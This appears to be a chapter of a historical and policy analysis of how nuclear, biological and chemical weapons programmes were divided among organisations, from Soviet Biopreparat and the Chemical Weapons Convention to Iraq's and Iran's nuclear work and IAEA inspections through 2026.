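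The American case concerns tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in American warheads. About 5.5 per cent of it decays each year, so an arsenal needs a continuing supply. The government's last reactor for making it shut down in 1988. Ten years later the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, chose to produce it in power reactors run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal electricity agency that Lilienthal had led before he led the AEC. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee began making tritium in 2003 while continuing to generate electricity for sale.

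Officials argued that this broke no rule. Tritium is not fissile, American law on using material from commercial reactors in weapons restricts only fissile material, and the Authority belongs to the government. Opponents said that, whatever the material's legal category, the United States was doing what it told other countries not to do.

Foreign partners still have some influence over Watts Bar's fuel supply. Uranium enriched with Urenco's technology comes with promises of peaceful use, and American policy has been to fuel tritium production only with uranium free of such promises. After the last enrichment plant using American technology closed in 2013, the government had to draw on old stocks, including surplus weapons uranium that it diluted. In 2014 the government's auditors questioned whether officials were reading the agreements too strictly.

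### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

The case for monitoring civilian nuclear material rests on the assumption that civilian programmes help states build nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this link even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and concluded that no civilian assistance is proliferation-proof.

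Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found, more reassuringly, that states with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely than those without them to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that a power programme adds technical capacity. His argument, which fits Sweden well, is that it also draws foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and leaves the state dependent on imports that sanctions could stop.

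The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted power programmes. Many countries with cooperation agreements never built a power station. A research reactor and a few dozen trained physicists may give a country skills without an electricity supply that its government fears losing. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, also from 2009, found that sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment, made states more likely to acquire weapons, which suggests that the type of assistance matters.

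Both studies also include very few weapons programmes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 programmes began in 7,000 country-years, and that countries had civilian help in half of those country-years. If ten programmes began in the half with help and five in the other half, help doubles the yearly risk of starting a programme, but only from 0.14 to 0.29 per cent. Moving two programmes from the first group to the second would make the split eight to seven, and the effect would almost vanish. Researchers disagree about when several programmes began, including South Africa's.

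Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that wants to keep a weapons option open has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, so the help may partly reflect an existing interest in weapons. Fuhrmann's evidence supports caution about what suppliers transfer, and Miller's weakens the case for treating every new power station as a step towards a bomb.

### Can states build centrifuges unaided?

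R. Scott Kemp, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that controls on technology have already lost much of their effectiveness. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that most succeeded without foreign help or controlled imports, often with small teams and modest industrial resources. He considers Pakistan and Iran, which relied on stolen or smuggled designs, atypical, although they have shaped how people think about centrifuges. He concludes that preventing proliferation depends more on persuading states not to want weapons than on denying them equipment.

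His argument suggests that enrichment, like weapon design in the Nth Country Experiment, is easier than expected. If most industrial states can build centrifuges, export controls are based on an overestimate of how hard it is to produce nuclear material. A centrifuge plant is also smaller and uses far less power than the enrichment plants of the 1940s, so outsiders may not notice it.

The main reply is that making a centrifuge work is much easier than running thousands of them together for years. A laboratory that has run a few centrifuges must still manufacture them to a consistent standard, supply them with uranium gas and keep them from breaking. Libya, the Khan network's biggest customer, never operated a production plant. Hymans's work on badly managed programmes also supports this reply, since the countries that worry their neighbours most may lack the kind of organisations that made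 Kemp's successful cases possible.

Libya's failure is inconclusive evidence, because buying from smugglers may have contributed to it. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has argued that foreign help can slow a programme when leaders rely on it instead of training their own engineers. A country that develops its own machines at least understands why they fail. If Montgomery is right, export controls work best against states that try to buy a shortcut, and least well against a patient government with competent engineers and no need for outside suppliers.

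## 1969–1997: biological and chemical weapons programmes

Biological weapons programmes have no equivalent of uranium enrichment. Most of the organisms and equipment also have legitimate uses, so an inspector cannot follow one scarce material from plant to weapon. The way a state divided the work therefore mainly affected whether specialists could pass on their skills and whether outsiders could find the programme.

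### The American programme in 1969

President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. At that time the Army did the research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, produced the agents and filled the weapons at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and ran tests at Dugway in Utah. All three sites came under its Materiel Command, so the president could close them through one chain of command. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States destroyed its stockpile in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

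Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, estimates that the programme cost about $700 million over 27 years and produced a small arsenal that never suited the armed forces. She blames poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. The sites shared a command, but in her reply to Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), who reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, she added that the programme had no strong manager like Groves to keep politicians informed and money coming in, so projects stopped and started.

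Secrecy also let one part of the government contradict the president. Since 1965 the FBI and the Army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological work. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme continued. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and that the messages stopped by the middle of the year. After interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, he concluded that the messages had not affected Soviet decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests, however, that they may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their offensive programme.

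### The Soviet expansion

Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text. They dropped two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing.

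Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing military programme, with persuading the Soviet leadership to back a new biological weapons programme. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists said that he cared more about funding and influence than about weapons.

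### Who commanded Biopreparat

The older part of the Soviet biological weapons programme began in the late 1920s and openly belonged to the military. In 1973 the government added Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation. In *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov (1999) describe a system in which the official superior often did not hold the real authority.

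| Part of the system | Official superior | Supervision in practice | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk | Ministry of Defence | The ministry's 15th Directorate | Military research, development and production |
| Biopreparat | Civilian administration for the microbiological industry | The 15th Directorate, with Defence Ministry money | Civilian biotechnology, weapons research and reserve factories |
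| Agricultural institutes | Ministry of Agriculture | Probably the Ministry of Defence | Weapons against livestock and crops |
| Anti-plague institutes | Ministry of Health | Ministry of Health, with some exchange of senior staff | Public health and defence against disease |

A lieutenant general headed Biopreparat. A secret council of scientists, officials and officers approved its programmes, and the 15th Directorate coordinated its work with that of the military institutes. Biopreparat was organisationally separate from those institutes but not independently controlled, since the same officers supervised both networks.

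Estimates of the system's size vary because authors count different things. Bozheyeva and colleagues give about 40 facilities for Biopreparat alone, while Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 for all four parts. An undated account from the Federation of American Scientists puts 25,000 to 32,000 people in the wider network and about 10,000 more in the Defence Ministry's laboratories.

Biopreparat was an effective cover because much of its civilian work was real. By the Federation's account, about half of its staff developed new weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes. A foreign visitor to one of its institutes would have found biologists and ordinary equipment, with a plausible civilian reason for both, and the Convention had no inspectors who could investigate further.

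### Factories in reserve

The Soviet Union planned to make most of its biological weapons only when a major war seemed near, and it kept factories ready to do so. Bozheyeva and colleagues count six of these factories, while Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have started making thousands of tons within a year of an order. This arrangement preserved the capacity to produce weapons while limiting the stock that anyone could steal or discover.

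The best-known reserve factory was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Construction began in 1982 behind a civilian biotechnology plant called Progress, which supplied the secret site with heat, electricity and trained staff. Outsiders knew the site only by a post office box number. Its director came from another Biopreparat facility and his deputy from the military institute at Kirov. The staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991, and the factory never ran at full capacity.

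### What the leaders knew

The Soviet authorities kept the biological programme more secret than the nuclear one because it was illegal. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to learn about high-level decisions, and that few people in the General Staff knew of the programme when its expansion was under discussion. Former scientists could only guess how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. Security officers told them that the Americans were still developing such weapons, and most staff could not check this.

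The secrecy also weakened the Soviet leadership. After the director of a major Soviet institute defected to Britain in October 1989, the American and British governments began pressing Mikhail Gorbachev to close the programme, raising it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew the programme existed, though he denied it. But Leitenberg also reports that military officials habitually lied to him and the rest of the Politburo, so he may not have known its full extent.

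His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it. He apparently thought that a decree would be enough, and he kept on the officers who had advised him to continue it. That September, Russia agreed to let the Americans and British visit its military sites, but its negotiators obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996. Western aid for converting the old facilities did give outsiders access to the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, where they confirmed that the work had become civilian. The three main military institutes were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and outsiders could not tell whether offensive work continued there.

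De Klerk had appointed an outside auditor when he dismantled South Africa's nuclear weapons. Yeltsin had the same formal authority but relied on the Soviet programme's own managers to carry out and report its closure. In the veto model, a common superior decides for everyone below. In the Soviet case, subordinates could not lawfully refuse an order to stop, but they knew so much more than their superior that they could evade it.

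### Compartments and practical skill

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, asked why these large programmes achieved so little for their cost. Between 2008 and 2012 she interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, and she also spent two years on fieldwork in Kazakhstan. She concluded that acquiring skill was a greater obstacle than obtaining equipment or published science, because living organisms behave unpredictably and staff learn to handle them through long practice.

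Much of that skill is tacit, like the workshop experience the Nth Country physicists did without. This matters for later arguments about biological data in AI training. Some of the skill belongs to a team, because each member knows only part of the process. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people can pass on such knowledge only by working together for a long time, which compartmentalisation prevents. An earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley 2012), adds that covert programmes suffer most because they have to restrict contact between people more tightly.

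Stepnogorsk is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example of a difficult transfer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from the military institute at Sverdlovsk and killed about 70 people, and the authorities later moved production to Kazakhstan. Documents alone were apparently not enough, since Bozheyeva and colleagues record that core specialists and equipment also moved between 1984 and 1987. The Stepnogorsk team completed its own weapons-grade agent in 1988, nine years after the accident. At least three of those years passed before construction began, so the difficulty of transferring skill explains only part of the delay. The dates are also uncertain, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in her reply to reviewers that Stepnogorsk completed the production process in the early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the later transfer of staff.

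Her wider evidence comes from comparing programmes. Both superpowers suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams. In the Soviet Union the institutes were far apart, rivals withheld cooperation, and some staff falsified results. A laboratory that solved a problem often had no way to share the solution with others. By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, although it had started about twenty years earlier. It then spent two more decades and a great deal of money without producing weapons based on genetically engineered organisms.

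In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Kathleen Vogel studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan and likewise concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough without the staff's accumulated experience. Her conclusion supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's, but the two researchers collaborate closely, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

### How far did the programme fail?

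In their long 2012 history of the Soviet programme, based on interviews, memoirs and Russian journalism, Leitenberg and Zilinskas agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that the programme fell short of its aims. Leitenberg notes that in 1990 the stockpile still held only genetically unmodified organisms. But he also reports that the Soviet Union had by then tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, and he stresses its enormous reserve capacity, so the programme could still be very dangerous despite wasting most of its money.

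Zilinskas gives other explanations for the slow progress. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and the ban on teaching it left few biologists able to do the new work. Many generals preferred nuclear weapons and gave biology little support in the 1960s. Dividing the work into compartments made these problems worse, but nobody can say how much faster an open Soviet programme would have moved.

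Hymans, whose work on nuclear programmes makes him sympathetic to her approach, raised a harder objection in his review for Eden and colleagues. He asked how the Soviet organisation achieved anything if it was the opposite of what science needs. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists some protection from Moscow, whereas scientists in Iraq's much smaller programme had no protection from Saddam Hussein.

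Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the KGB, the Communist Party and the official trade unions were present in every Soviet facility. She credits the successes to a few directors who worked around these obstacles. She also pointed to South Africa's biological programme, whose director, Wouter Basson, was entirely free of political and military control and used that freedom to enrich himself. His case counters the claim that freedom is enough, and is similar to that of Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. It doesn't rule out Hymans's suggestion, because some of the Soviet directors may have succeeded only because Moscow could not watch all of them.

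Hymans also questioned what counts as failure. He wrote that the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown the other way. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reserves the word "weapon" for something that has passed through production and testing and can reliably cause mass casualties. Her definition suits a military programme, but people living near the plant are at risk well before a product meets it.

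All of these authors rely heavily on people from the civilian side. Zilinskas warned in an earlier paper that the larger and more important part of the programme belonged to the Defence Ministry and remained unknown to outsiders. The military institutes may have shared skills better than Biopreparat did. If so, the evidence overstates how much compartments slowed the whole system.

### Judging chemicals by purpose

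The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force on 29 April 1997, concentrates lawful production of the most dangerous chemicals in a few places where inspectors can watch it.

Many poisonous chemicals have ordinary uses, so a simple list of banned substances would not work. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which the German army used as a weapon in 1915. The Convention therefore treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and amounts that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. International investigators concluded that Syrian air force helicopters dropped chlorine cylinders on opposition-held towns, which made the chlorine a chemical weapon under this definition, although it would have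 been legal at a waterworks.

The rule also covers chemicals the negotiators did not think of. The nerve agent that poisoned several people in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the treaty's lists, but the treaty already forbade using it to attack people. The members added its chemical family to the lists in 2019.

However, purpose is difficult to prove. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule, and Hymans called its definition almost a "post-modern parody" because it depends on whether a state's lawyers can find another excuse for having the material. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem through declarations, quantity limits and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

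### One small factory per country

The strictest limits apply to Schedule 1, the treaty's list of chemicals with a high weapons risk and little or no commercial use. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total for permitted purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year. By comparison, Russia declared a stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined. The treaty also restricts where a state may make Schedule 1 chemicals.

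| Permitted place | Number in each state | Limit on production | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main small-scale facility | One | The state's overall limit of one tonne | Yes |
| Extra facility for protective work | One | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Approved research, medical or pharmaceutical sites | No fixed number | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories doing research, medical or pharmaceutical work | No fixed number | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

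The treaty also limits the size of the main facility's reaction vessels, so a state cannot keep a large factory there and promise to run it slowly. The Soviet reserve plants would have exceeded such a limit even when idle.

Concentrating work at fewer sites lets inspectors visit each one more often. With ten visits a year, they could inspect a single site about every five weeks, but if there were forty sites, they could visit each only once in four years on average. Small quantities also help inspectors. If measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 10 kg at a site handling one tonne and 10 tonnes at a plant handling 1,000 tonnes.

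The legal effect may matter more than either. Inspectors who find a large amount of a Schedule 1 chemical outside the permitted sites do not have to work out what its owner intended, because making it there is already a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had proposed the same rule for unlicensed uranium mines.

These rules do not divide power within the state. The government approves its own main facility and employs or supervises the people who run it, so it keeps a trained team that could help restart a weapons programme. Inspectors can report a violation but cannot veto production. The cap on quantity limits the harm if the government breaks the rules using only that site.

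Routine visits also cannot find a secret plant elsewhere. The Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory to look for one, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. There are far too many ordinary chemical plants to inspect constantly. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentions criticism that the OPCW has paid too much attention to former weapons sites and too little to civilian ones.

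### Dispersal and inspection

Dividing a weapons programme among several sites limits what each can do only if no site can carry out every stage alone. A thief or disloyal director at a site that handles one of three stages gets only that stage, while one at a site that handles all three gets the whole process. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk was designed for both production and weaponisation, and the Soviet Union had at least five other reserve plants. Having several plants protected the programme against bombing or accidents and gave foreign governments more places to find, but it did not make any one plant much less dangerous.

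Splitting the stages among separate sites creates a different problem for inspectors. A laboratory that only studies a disease, or a factory that only grows microbes, has an innocent explanation, and evidence of a weapons purpose may appear only when someone compares several sites. Biopreparat's institutes benefited from this. Inspectors would have needed access to all the main sites and the right to compare their records, staff and deliveries. Because the work was compartmentalised, even most people inside the programme could not do this.

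A state that wants both benefits could keep dangerous production in a few declared places and give separate bodies the power to approve, use and inspect it. The Chemical Weapons Convention assigns only inspection to a separate body. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours adding routine visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, covering civilian and biodefence sites equally. She argues that even imperfect inspections would disrupt a secret programme, because its managers would separate their staff further, making it harder for staff to learn from each other.

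## 1981–2026: inspectors and the divided programmes of Iraq and Iran

Iraq and Iran both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let IAEA inspectors into their civilian nuclear sites, but hid their weapons work from them. Iraq's work stayed secret for about ten years and came to light only after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War. Details of Iran's work emerged gradually from 2002, and its leaders still deny that it took place.

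### Iraq after the bombing of its reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, before it started up. The reactor belonged to Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission and was subject to safeguards. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, drew on Iraqi documents and interviews with scientists and officials for *Unclear Physics* (2016). She concludes that the programme had been drifting before the attack, and that Saddam Hussein committed to a secret weapons effort after it. He released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had detained, to lead the work.

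Iraq stayed in the treaty. About twice a year the commission showed inspectors the reactor fuel it had declared at Tuwaitha, while Jafar's staff worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. In November 1990 the inspectors correctly found that none of the declared fuel was missing, but this revealed nothing about the enrichment work.

The secret side then split as well. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of military industry, took one enrichment team from Jafar and set it to work on centrifuges at a separate site. He later took over Jafar's organisation, under the cover name Petrochemical Project 3. Its weapon designers got their own site at Al Atheer, south of Baghdad, which Iraq passed off as a materials research centre.

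### What inspectors found in 1991

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 obliged Iraq to open every nuclear site, declared or not. In June, inspectors chased a convoy of lorries and photographed the loads while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The lorries carried parts of machines for electromagnetic enrichment, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge in the 1940s. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

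In September another team found documents in Baghdad, including a progress report from Al Atheer which showed that the site was there to develop a weapon. When the team refused to give papers back, Iraqi guards held it in a car park for four days. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Atheer's main buildings in 1992. By then Iraq had enriched far too little uranium for a bomb.

After Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraq admitted that Kamel had ordered scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb with it. He gave the order after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991. A single order from the leadership had ended the nine-year separation between the inspected commission and the hidden programme.

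Braut-Hegghammer thinks internal division slowed the Iraqis badly. Saddam had weakened the institutions that might have checked what his scientists told him, so managers could overstate their progress, and rival teams competed for staff and for Hussein Kamel's favour. Hymans, whose theory of failed programmes appeared earlier, puts more of the blame on rulers who interfere, while Braut-Hegghammer stresses how little a ruler may know about what he has ordered. Even so, she believes Iraq was getting close to a weapon by 1991, which means that division helped delay the programme but it failed because of the war.

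### Iran's civilian agency and its weapons bodies

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), founded in 1974, is a civilian body whose head answers to the president. It runs the plants that Iran has declared to the IAEA, including the enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exile group exposed in 2002.

Bodies tied to Iran's defence ministry did the weapons work. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) traces this work to a Physics Research Center, which supplied people, equipment and material to the AMAD Plan. The plan was a crash weapons programme of the early 2000s, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and the paper counts nearly twenty major sites. Much of its evidence comes from an archive that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and Iran calls such material forged. The account is informed but hardly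 neutral, since Albright, Burkhard and Stricker also want tougher sanctions on Iran.

The AEOI and the weapons bodies were never fully separate. The IAEA assessed that uranium metal the weapons bodies used at the Lavisan-Shian site came from about 10 kg that an AEOI laboratory in Tehran had made without declaring it. The IAEA still cannot tell whether the rest of the metal is missing, used up or mixed into declared stock.

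### The assessment of May 2025 and Iran's answer

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, gives the agency's fullest judgement on the hidden sites. Its governing board had requested the assessment six months earlier. In a statement quoted by The National (2025), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, repeated the main finding that three sites, and possibly others, had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. The agency did not call it a weapons programme or use the name AMAD. It also reported "no credible indications of ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

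Iran replied on 3 June in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), calling the finding unsubstantiated and saying that it "did not and does not have any undeclared nuclear activities or materials".

| Site | The IAEA's assessment | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Staff processed natural uranium for test components in 2003 | The city took the land for a road, and the IAEA closed the matter long ago |
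| Marivan | Explosive tests in 2003 | A former mine, where crews later destroyed old munitions |
| Varamin | A pilot plant for converting uranium, until 2003 | A plant extracting sodium sulphate, closed because it did not pay |
| Turquzabad | A store for equipment and material from the other sites, until 2018 | Ordinary warehouses and scrap, with uranium traces probably left by saboteurs |

Iran's best argument is that the agency relied on photographs and documents from Israel, which was attacking Iran's nuclear sites and killing its scientists. Outsiders cannot check that material. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* records that inspectors took their own samples at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan in 2019 and 2020 and found processed uranium at all three. The agency accepted contamination from a foreign-run mine as a possible explanation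 for Marivan, but it has received no credible explanation for the other two sites.

Much of the disagreement about what happened after 2003 concerns the word "structured". Albright and colleagues call it misleading because they think the weapons effort continued on a smaller scale and was better hidden. The Arms Control Association reads the sentence containing it as a finding that Iran had no illicit programme in 2025, and notes that American intelligence agreed. A few scattered studies by people who used to work together could fit both descriptions.

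### SPND and Fordow

Fakhrizadeh kept a core of his staff together after 2003 in a series of new offices. From 2011 he led the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials SPND, under the defence ministry. The United States has sanctioned it since 2014 and describes it as AMAD's successor. SPND also does ordinary defence research, which gives its specialists a lawful reason to work there, much as civilian biotechnology did for Biopreparat's staff. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, reportedly with a remote-controlled machine gun, in an attack generally attributed to Israel. Israel killed more than a dozen other nuclear scientists in June 2025. If much of the skill is tacit, those deaths reduced Iran's capability more than the loss of documents would have.

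Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, apparently moved from Iran's weapons programme to its civilian one. Albright and colleagues write that AMAD's planners began it, under the codename al Ghadir, to enrich low-enriched uranium from Natanz to weapon grade, and that construction continued in secret after AMAD ended. Western governments exposed the site in 2009. Iran then placed it under safeguards, and the AEOI ran it as a declared civilian plant. Iran has always said that it built Fordow as a protected back-up for Natanz.

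If the archive is genuine, a plant designed for making nuclear weapons became legal through a change of operator and a declaration to the IAEA, while its tunnels and centrifuge halls remained in place.

### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) lists seven declared sites that were damaged, including Fordow and Natanz, all of which had held declared nuclear material.

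The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled it in November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the first strikes, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Bombs usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Grossi likewise says Iran could make up to ten bombs if it enriched the material further and decided to build them.

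Since June 2025, inspectors have not known where all of this uranium is. In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Another 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium is unaccounted for. Inspectors have returned to the Bushehr power station, but not to any of the bombed sites.

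The report singles out an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the bombing. Inspectors were due there on 13 June 2025, the day the attack began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi said in June that most people believed the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was still near there.

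The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. Iran says inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Grossi asked again for "gradual, technical steps" on 18 November. By late November, officials in Washington were discussing strikes on a site called Pickaxe Mountain, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump administration debates targeting top Iranian leaders to end war*.

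### Did division give deniability?

Dividing the work among separate organisations hid Iraq's weapons programme for as long as inspectors looked only at declared material. Iraq's atomic energy commission could produce a clean and accurate inspection record. The discovery of the undeclared work after 1991 embarrassed the inspectors and led to the Additional Protocol.

Iran had to hide its work from better-informed inspectors and from hostile intelligence services, and was less successful. Uranium was the main weakness in its cover. A government can explain away evidence of design studies and explosive tests, but uranium particles remain after a building is demolished and can link one site to another. Each time the weapons bodies handled nuclear material, they left evidence that the IAEA could trace and gave it legal grounds to investigate.

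Hiding also took a lot of effort. According to the agency, staff at Varamin sorted contaminated equipment and packed it into shipping containers, and Iran stored material and equipment at Turquzabad for about nine years. Iran also demolished buildings elsewhere. Equipment could not be used to convert uranium while it was packed in containers, which supports Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that imperfect inspections can still disrupt a secret programme.

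Iran has kept legal deniability. More than twenty years after AMAD, it can still contest the IAEA's conclusion, which covers undeclared material and a "structured nuclear programme". This did not prevent the attacks, and much of the bombing hit the AEOI's plants, which were part of the open, civilian side of the programme, because of suspicions about the hidden side. In 2024 Iran accounted for 493 of the 682 inspections in the 32 states without an additional protocol in force, according to figures its Permanent Mission cites from the agency.

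### Could Iran stop without giving up the option?

Iran offers the clearest evidence for this claim. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that it had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They defined that programme as weapon design, weaponisation and secret uranium conversion and enrichment, and explicitly excluded the declared civilian work. Without the division between organisations, they could not have made this distinction. Iran could halt the work of the weapons bodies with little technical loss while the AEOI continued the slow and expensive job of learning to enrich uranium.

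Over the next two decades the AEOI progressed from a pilot plant to a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, mostly under inspection. Iran is the only treaty member without nuclear weapons to have accumulated such material. Grossi told NBC News in March 2026 that there was "no clear objective" for it, but also said inspectors had found no systematic programme to make weapons, according to Dawn's *Atomic agency head says no proof of Iran nuclear weapons programme* (2026).

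There are two reasons for caution. If Albright and colleagues are right, Iran slowed its weapons work in 2003 rather than stopping it, so the example shows concealment as much as restraint. Other governments also saw Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly as a threat, and it was the stated reason for the attacks that buried or scattered the material. Iraq's case does not settle the matter, because Saddam never voluntarily halted his programme before the war.

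### Who held the choice?

In both countries the leadership had authority over the separate organisations. Hussein Kamel's 1990 order covered both the safeguarded fuel and the weapon designers. In Iran the AEOI answers to the president and SPND to the defence minister, but the supreme leader has authority over both men. No Iranian body is known to have had the power to refuse him.

For years Iran's main public assurance was Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons, which its reply to the IAEA cites twice. That restraint was one man's decision, and his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, may not share it. In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* relayed a New York Times report that American agencies thought Mojtaba more interested in a weapon than his father had been. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing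 nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported that he wanted a warhead for a long-range missile. By early December a Hebrew commentary on Ynet, based partly on talks with Israeli security officials, claimed that he had told his staff in principle to renew the weapons project.

These reports come from governments at war with Iran, and nobody has published the evidence. American agencies said in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and investigators later found that the programme had ended in 1991. But Iran's organisations would have looked much the same whether the reports were true or false. Iran had divided the work between the AEOI and SPND, so outsiders had no organisation whose consent they could watch for.

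Braut-Hegghammer's account of Saddam shows that a leader can have formal authority without control. An Iranian leader who orders a bomb could get inflated reports, slow work or quiet evasion. These might delay him, but no government could safely rely on that delay.

### How much time the separation buys

A state can usually prepare the material and the rest of the weapon at the same time. The total time is then the longer of the two, plus the time needed to turn the finished material into weapon parts. If the material takes five years, the rest of the weapon one year and the final conversion three weeks (the top of the IAEA's range for a pure uranium compound), the weapon takes five years and three weeks. The weapons department could sit idle for the first four years without delaying it.

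If the state has enough 60 per cent uranium to reach weapon grade in two weeks, the wait falls to a year and three weeks, nearly all of it for weaponisation. Keeping the weapons side idle now provides no delay beyond that weaponisation time. If earlier research has left only three months of weaponisation work, the wait is under four months.

Other governments may get even less warning. In this example, a state that secretly finished the rest of the weapon before taking the uranium would need five weeks. Separation therefore gives the most protection when the weapons side is idle and out of practice.

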